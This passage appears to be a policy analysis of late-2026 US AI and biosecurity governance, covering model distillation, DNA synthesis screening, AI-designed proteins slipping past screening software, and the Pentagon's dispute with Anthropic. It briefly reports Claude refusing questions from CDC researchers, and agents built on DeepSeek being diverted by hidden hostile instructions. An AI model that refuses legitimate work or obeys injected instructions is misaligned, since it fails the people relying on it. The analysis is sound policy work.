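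OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a House committee a year later. Anthropic published more detail in February 2026, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its family of models. By its count, MiniMax conducted more than 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic said it identified the companies from network addresses, account details and information from industry partners.

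In the final stage of training, a small set of good examples can have a large effect, even though it is tiny beside the trillions of words in a model's basic training data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one such stage for its R1 model, so its share of 150,000 exchanges could matter if it selected them well. This is a reason to take the accusation seriously, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

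Anthropic can see what an account asked, but not what the customer did afterwards. It also competes with the companies it accused and favours strict chip controls. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that their web data might have contained text generated by such models. Outsiders would need the account records and the training data to settle this, and neither side has released them.

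The White House accepted the companies' general claim. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate their defences and consider ways to punish those responsible. Executive Order 14409 is also meant to protect American intellectual property from foreign adversaries.

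Most of the practical work is still left to the companies, which can check customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and hide a model's detailed reasoning. Each measure also burdens honest customers. A researcher who sends thousands of similar questions to test a model can look much like someone trying to copy it. Legal remedies are uncertain because distillation breaks a developer's terms of service but doesn't clearly infringe copyright.

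### Why industry resists one safeguard and welcomes another

Chip controls and weight security have the same purpose, but they affect companies' income in opposite ways. A chipmaker loses a sale when the Bureau refuses a licence, while a developer that protects its weights keeps an asset that may have cost billions to create. Federal help against distillation also supports the developer's own terms of service.

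The companies that lose sales to chip controls are also few and powerful. Banks told Huang at a December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act. Most AI developers buy chips, so a sale that the Bureau blocks can leave more for them and fewer for their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's support for strict controls is therefore in its commercial interest and consistent with its stated concern for security.

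Weight security is also voluntary for now, while chipmakers must comply with licence requirements by law. That may explain as much of the difference as money does. To reach the highest RAND security levels, a laboratory would have to isolate its machines, screen its staff strictly and limit what researchers can access, which would slow its work. Developers might well object if the government required these measures.

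Nvidia's recent change of position is some evidence that commercial conditions influence its stance. The company was selling little in China and had more orders elsewhere than it could fill by the time it accepted tracking and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that it was open to export limits. Congress was also investigating the company, so political pressure could also explain the change. If demand in other countries weakens, Nvidia will have a stronger reason to ask for access to the Chinese market again.

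## Safeguards against biological weapons

Building a virus from a computer file requires DNA, a physical product whose purchase the government can check, as it can with the chips a country needs to train a frontier model. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The policy came fifteen months after its deadline and does not cover customers who take no federal money.

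### From a computer file to a pathogen

Someone who wants to make a virus without a natural sample has to find or design its genetic sequence, obtain genetic material with that sequence, and turn the material into a working virus in a laboratory. Language models can give advice at each stage. Biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, can propose new sequences. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) say AI could be used at nearly every step in developing a weapon, but they still call synthesis the key point for catching misuse because that is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

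Many laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier receives the whole sequence, knows who is paying and can refuse the order, whether the customer got the sequence from an American chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook. Most safeguards on AI models depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, but screening DNA orders would still work if the weights were stolen.

The danger is older than modern AI. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists in New York published a method of making infectious poliovirus from synthetic material, without starting from live virus. In 2018 a Canadian team did the same for horsepox, a relative of smallpox that many had thought too large and complicated to build. Both teams were experts, and some biologists argue that tacit knowledge,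 the practical skill that people learn in the lab and cannot easily write down, is a bigger barrier to misuse than access to DNA.

### How much AI models help

"Uplift" is the ability a person gains from a model beyond what existing tools, such as internet searches, already give them. The best direct evidence about novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), from the research group Active Site. Between June and August 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet either with or without language models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

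Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

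Only nine people finished, too few for the main comparison to detect anything but a very large effect. The trial is good evidence that models of that period did not turn novices into competent virologists over one summer, but it provides little evidence about smaller gains or about people who already had some training.

The trial also cannot settle the risk from present models, partly because they score higher on tests. RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. They took this to mean that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. If bad advice held the participants back, a more accurate model could help people who are no more skilled in the lab, but it would help less if clumsiness was the main problem. Researchers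 would need to repeat the trial with newer models to find out, and nobody appears to have published such a repeat. Even a prompt repeat would lag behind the technology, since this trial was published about six months after it ended.

Developers cannot wait for trials like this before each release, so they set their own thresholds and rely mostly on quicker tests. OpenAI treats a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and as "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one. It first applied the High safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, as a precaution. Anthropic also distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. It tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training.

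Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. The reported uplift is compatible with the trial, because a well-resourced team can supply the laboratory skill that a novice lacks. But it is a developer's judgement about its own product, and outsiders have no experiment of similar quality to check it against.

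The two kinds of threshold roughly match a distinction Hopkins draws in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Language models mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, for which vaccines or treatments may exist. Some biological models could also raise the maximum harm by helping to design a pathogen that spreads more easily or evades those vaccines or treatments. Hopkins adds that the distinction is fading, since language models can now operate biological models. She advises CAISI to focus its biological tests on pandemic risks, because dozens of separate evaluations would be costly and could draw attention to lesser dangers.

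### How a supplier screens an order

A supplier's software compares the ordered DNA sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins the DNA could encode, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein. Under federal guidance from 2010, the software flagged an order if its closest known match was a regulated organism or toxin, and a human expert then reviewed it. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so the software raises false alarms, especially over short sequences.

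The supplier also verifies the customer's identity, checks the name against lists of sanctioned people, and watches for signs that the stated purpose is false. If the sequence is worrying, it asks about the customer's institution and intended use. A supplier that cannot resolve its doubts can refuse the order and contact the FBI. The 2010 guidance advised suppliers to keep records for eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting people who possess biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

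In 2006 a Guardian journalist showed what could happen without these checks by obtaining a 78-letter fragment of smallpox DNA, using an invented company name and a London house as the delivery address. The fragment was harmless because the full genome has about 185,000 letters, but the article embarrassed the industry. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common practices.

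The companies soon disagreed about cost. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed fully automatic checks against a preselected, regularly updated list of worrying sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper than paying experts to review matches. Critics said the method would catch fewer dangerous sequences, and its supporters withdrew it within months. The price of DNA was falling, so expert review was taking a growing share of the revenue from each order.

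### When AI redesigns a protein

Comparison with a list works best when a threat resembles something on the list. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues examined whether AI could produce threats that lack this resemblance. They used openly available design software to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, aiming to change each protein's sequence while keeping the shape it needs to work. They then ran the results through four screening programs used by the industry.

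The programs did not reliably detect the altered versions. After the researchers worked with the programs' makers on repairs, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to keep their original function.

The team did all this on computers and made none of the proteins. Some versions that software predicted would work might have failed in a laboratory, so the study shows a weakness in screening but does not measure how many usable weapons could pass. It also shows that the industry can repair such a weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it, if researchers tell the companies first. The team put the most sensitive data under controlled access instead of publishing it, which limits what outsiders can check but avoids giving attackers a set of examples.

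### From the 2024 framework to the 2026 policy

Biden's framework for synthesis screening, published on 29 April 2024, required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy from compliant suppliers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned stages of requirements. From April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, against lists of regulated agents. From 13 October 2026, they would check stretches as short as 50 nucleotides. They would also look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unlisted organisms, and try to detect short pieces that a customer could join together.

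On 5 May 2025, days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 90 days to revise or replace the framework and strengthen enforcement, and sought to extend screening to research without federal funding. The AI Action Plan repeated the funding condition that July. It also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers, since someone could split an order among several companies so that none saw the whole sequence. Hopkins suggested that an independent body collect the reports so that suppliers wouldn't see their competitors' orders, but thought Congress would probably have to fund it.

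The White House missed the deadline of early August 2025, and for more than a year suppliers could not be sure which rules applied. The health department's official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that a revision or replacement was coming. Epstein and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Trump's order had countermanded the old requirements. Yet Ram, writing on 2 October 2026 in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, expected the second stage to begin eleven days later and noted that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised for it. Companies that had spent money preparing for the second stage could not tell whether the government still wanted it.

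The replacement, a policy called NSTM-6, appeared on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, describes its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone receiving federal life-sciences money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

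- screen orders of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the method for identifying them. It will also send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. This is a large change from the 2024 framework, which let suppliers attest to their own compliance. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. False statements about compliance can also lead to a claim of defrauding the government.

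The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will not fully apply until October 2027. As of December 2026, the United States has therefore adopted a stricter rule than Biden's, but it is not yet in force in most laboratories.

Trump's May 2025 order also led to a second restriction on biology. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* reports that a policy dated 20 July 2026 forbids federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. This policy also missed the order's deadline, which was 120 days. It uses the same penalties as the screening policy, including the five-year ban. The administration objects to burdens on AI developers but has placed heavy ones on university biologists, which is easier because it funds their work.

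### The bills in Congress

Congress has not required screening across the whole market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would have NIST set up a place to test biosecurity tools (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill on the same subject was introduced on 31 August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

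Both bills were still pending in mid-November, and they will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. A statute would also be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a future president can revise, as Trump did when he replaced Biden's framework. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations would weaken suppliers' incentive to invest in screening.

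Other bills, proposed by members of both parties in September 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security protect biotechnology companies and genetic databases as critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. They would guard data and factories against intruders but would not stop a supplier from filling a dangerous order.

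### Why both parties support screening

Screening DNA orders avoids the dispute over delay that has dominated the debate on testing AI models, because AI companies can still release their models on schedule. The duty falls on a small industry and its customers, and the harm is easy to picture because a dangerous sequence would arrive by post. Screening also fits the administration's apparent preference for safeguards against weapons.

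The synthetic DNA industry largely wants screening to be compulsory. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a synthetic DNA provider, writes, "Companies do not usually ask the government to regulate them. Synthetic DNA providers do." Gammack explains that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale. A compulsory rule would remove that competitor's advantage. The industry's support is therefore partly self-interested, but it is compatible with the public interest, because an attacker would look for the least careful supplier.

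Conservatives can also support screening as industrial policy. Nearly all the independent companies that sell screening services are American, and Mehta and Hopkins compare them to American medicine-testing firms, which grew by helping manufacturers meet strict federal standards. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, on the website of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes a similar argument. Rivalry with China also contributes to support for screening. Cotton spoke of a Chinese biological threat after federal agents found an illegal laboratory that Chinese nationals ran near Las Vegas. In June 2026 life scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of mandatory screening.

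Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening between 2022 and early 2026, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The total includes letters, reports and bills that never passed, so it measures attention better than results. The delays probably owe more to a lack of capacity than to organised opposition, of which there is little. The health department's biosecurity work stalled after cuts to its staff and budget, and NIST must now carry out the new policy "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University praised the move from voluntary to verified screening but noted that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science.

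### Cost, private customers and foreign suppliers

Large suppliers can absorb the cost of screening more easily than small ones, so they might welcome rules that drive small ones out. Free software reduces this problem. SecureDNA, which began as a project at MIT, compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database, which keeps both the customer's design and the list of dangerous sequences private. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, offers another free program. Neither program removes the cost of investigating a suspicious customer. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also expects the new policy to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

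A more serious weakness is that grant conditions apply only to grantees. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and that figure understates the gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant. The policy can stop such a person only if suppliers that want federally funded customers also screen everybody else. Many may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires it, and a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

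Foreign suppliers present the same problem on a larger scale. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and the count gives small and large companies equal weight. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry's main consortium and say they follow its protocol.

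Mehta and Hopkins reply that foreign companies will adopt American rules in order to sell to Americans, who buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think domestic rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That estimate applies better to a law covering the whole American market than to a policy covering grantees. Other governments could help to cover the remaining orders, but Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary, and New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The European Commission has proposed compulsory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, but does not expect adoption before 2027.

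Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, has set more modest goals for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want enough secrecy about suppliers' practices that an attacker could not easily identify and approach the remaining 20%.

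### Benchtop machines

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework regulated the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 also requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Moving the check from the supplier to the machine is sensible as long as the owner cannot disable the check.

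Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the rule covers only new machines and leaves many older ones in use. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy the old machines back, but does not require them to. The number of old machines should fall as they wear out, though a person with bad intentions has a reason to keep an unscreened one running. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter dangerous organisms without synthesising DNA from scratch. She calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

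### Open biological models

The largest gap on the AI side concerns biological models that anyone can download. Evo 2, released in February 2025, took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is about 2% of the general threshold in Biden's reporting rule, but more than 22 times the rule's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the rule a month before the release. His voluntary review would not cover such a model either, because it applies only to models skilled at hacking.

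These models can already produce working designs. In a September 2025 preprint, Samuel King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs became functioning viruses. The result weakens the assumption that a dangerous sequence must resemble an existing one, but phages are among the simplest viruses, so it does not mean that a model could do the same for a human pathogen.

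Supporters of screening correctly reply that even a new design has to pass through a supplier or a machine before it can hurt anyone, but the supplier must then recognise a danger that isn't on any list. NIST has been developing benchmarks for whether software can recognise what a sequence does, and the policy's success against AI-designed threats will depend heavily on them. For known proteins, the Science study suggests that software can improve quickly, but nobody has comparable evidence for designs with no close natural relative.

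Hopkins proposes two controls earlier in the process. CAISI would offer to evaluate the few biological models that are as risky as frontier systems, and the government would restrict access to small sets of data that could enable a pandemic, such as measurements of how mutations affect transmission. As a similar precaution, Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But anyone who has downloaded an open model can train it further on the missing sequences, many of which are public. Data restrictions are therefore likely to work better for experiments that nobody has published yet.

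## Conditions on what the government buys

The White House required laboratories that receive federal grants to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Agencies can influence AI companies by putting similar conditions in contracts. This suits a government that wants fewer rules, because the conditions apply only to companies that sell to it. Congress doesn't have to create a regulator, because contracting officers already check whether suppliers meet the terms of their contracts.

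Purchasing conditions can also affect people who never deal with the government, since a developer may prefer to build one model that meets the government's terms rather than maintain two. But a large customer can sometimes get its own version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security agencies. These models had looser terms of use than the public version and could help with offensive cyber operations.

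### From policy to contract

A condition usually begins as an order or memorandum to officials. The White House budget office or a department then issues guidance, and contracting officers turn it into a contract clause. The clause binds the company only when it signs the contract. The agency tests the product before accepting it, and can end the contract if the company later breaks the clause.

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be "truth-seeking", which includes admitting uncertainty, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into them. The budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors can comply largely by disclosing documents, such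 as the standing instructions they give a model. A vendor that fails to correct a breach may lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

This condition concerns the content of answers, not theft or attack. It is also hard to test, because two officials can disagree on whether the same answer about immigration is neutral. The order allowed exceptions for national security systems, but in June 2026 Trump told the national security agencies not to use AI to "embed ideological bias" either.

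On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A company that signed would give up any right to forbid lawful uses.

### Chinese models

Agencies can also refuse a whole class of suppliers. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Navy and NASA told staff not to use the company's products. Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices. Officials mainly feared that users' data would go to China. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek that September, too late to have been the basis for these early bans. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

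The two justifications support different bans, one on DeepSeek's app and the other on its model. Blocking the app keeps data away from DeepSeek's servers, but an agency that downloaded the weights and ran them on its own machines would send the company nothing. CAISI's finding that hostile instructions easily diverted agents built on the model would still apply. The jailbreak results matter less in an office, where few employees have a reason to attack their own system.

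Congress adopted a wider restriction for the military in section 1532 of the defence act for 2026. It requires the Defense Department to keep its systems free of AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and also covers contractors' work for the department.

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would cover the whole executive branch. A federal council would publish a list of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use anything on it without an exception, such as one for research or testing. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill in 2025, and like the DNA-screening bills, it will lapse in January unless this Congress passes it. The council would also have to decide how to treat American products built on downloaded Chinese weights, whose origin a buyer may not know.

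### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets conditions for AI across the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. Its four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Trump gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so they could quickly bring in models from several vendors. He complained that earlier administrations had created "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Under adaptation, agencies should start from commercial or open-source products and build their own when those are unsuitable.

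The strictest condition, in the assurance section, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations linked this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A contract alone cannot remove a company's ability to switch off a model, so an agency that takes the clause literally has to run the model somewhere other than the developer's servers.

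Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including those on which they are subcontractors. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year. It can end the contract "for convenience", which generally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which can leave the supplier liable for the cost of a replacement. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the four headings to become contract requirements. Until they do, companies can't be sure what counts as a pattern of inconsistent conduct.

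Outsiders disagreed about whether the memorandum was a cautious step. The Arms Control Association grouped it with the June order on testing as a sign of a more "custodial" approach. EPIC, a privacy organisation, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Both views have some support, because Trump tightened the government's control over its suppliers while loosening some limits on the government itself. He rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its accompanying guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI. The new text still requires agencies to obey the Constitution and privacy law but has no comparable list.

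### Testing for reliability and control

The memorandum requires every system that agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines each term but sets no threshold for meeting it. The tests in this table are examples of how a buyer could check a model that summarises intelligence reports.

| Quality | Meaning in the memorandum | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Give it 300 ordinary reports and count the serious errors |
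| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Repeat the test with garbled text or hostile instructions hidden in the reports |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards chosen objectives | Change its instructions and measure how often its summaries follow them |
| Controllability | People can monitor it and correct it | Introduce a mistake and time how long an operator takes to notice and stop it |

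Even if a model makes no serious errors in 300 trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a system handling 10,000 reports a day could still make about 100 serious errors daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real work, and wartime conditions are difficult to reproduce in a test. Steerability is also hard to test because its definition refers to *internal* behaviour, while most tests examine only a model's outputs.

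The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. The department and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

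Trump asked for standard methods by 3 October. The Defense Department, through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence were to send them to the White House for review. The methods were then to be published "where appropriate", so some may stay secret. Trump also asked for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Better measurement would not settle every question about reliability. A model's refusal to do a task may be a failure or a safeguard, depending on whether anyone should have given it the task. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether some tasks should be given to a model.

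### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these terms technically, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

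In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. His formal designation on 3 March was narrower. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers conceded that contractors could still use Claude for other customers. One of the two designations even let them use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

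Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and he argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in private but said no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also argued that a supplier could hide restrictions in a new version of its model. Joel Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.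 He cited the "operational uncertainty" of relying on a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses.

The Pentagon has a strong argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and nobody in combat should have to call a supplier for permission. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. Amodei's warning about autonomous weapons was also the kind that a buyer who wants reliability should value, and the department could have tested his claim. The surveillance dispute was about what the law ought to allow, so testing could not have settled it.

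### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
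| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government. Michael wrote the risk assessment himself, although the department's rules assign that job to its under secretary for intelligence. He finished it one working day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped that claim and cited the danger of a "poisoned" update instead. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other "black box" models.

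The appeals court majority upheld the ban on Anthropic without requiring a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Judge Gregory Katsas treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" it, whatever the reason. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

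The different wording makes the two rulings largely compatible, but the courts disagreed about the First Amendment and drew different conclusions from what appear to be the same two incidents. In one, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the public version and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The appeals court counted this as evidence of risk, while Lin noted that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

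Lin had the better evidence on motive, especially Michael's email. The appeals court was right that an unexpected refusal could endanger soldiers even if the developer meant well, and tests can miss rare refusals. But that danger exists with every frontier model, so it doesn't explain why Hegseth singled out Anthropic. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can accept similar limits, perhaps because it trusts OpenAI more or has kept the final say in interpreting them.

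Katsas's reading could also apply far beyond these two limits. Training a model to refuse help with biological weapons, for example, also restricts what the product can do. An official would still have to show a reasonable security concern, which would be difficult in that case but easier for a safeguard that blocks legitimate cyber work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the agencies' needs. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty.

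The designation also differs from ordinary purchasing conditions, which a company can avoid by declining to sell to the government. Anthropic told the court that if the restrictions returned in full, its revenue from defence contractors and related customers would fall by 50% to 100%, costing it billions of dollars in 2026. Some of that business was unrelated to the military.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. As of 20 November, the court had not decided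 whether to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude. The department planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the military was not using Claude for "war activities". He also gave a simpler reason for the designation than sabotage, saying that weapons makers are part of the military's supply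 chain and that Anthropic's terms stop them from using Claude to develop weapons.

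## Company self-policing under the White House accord

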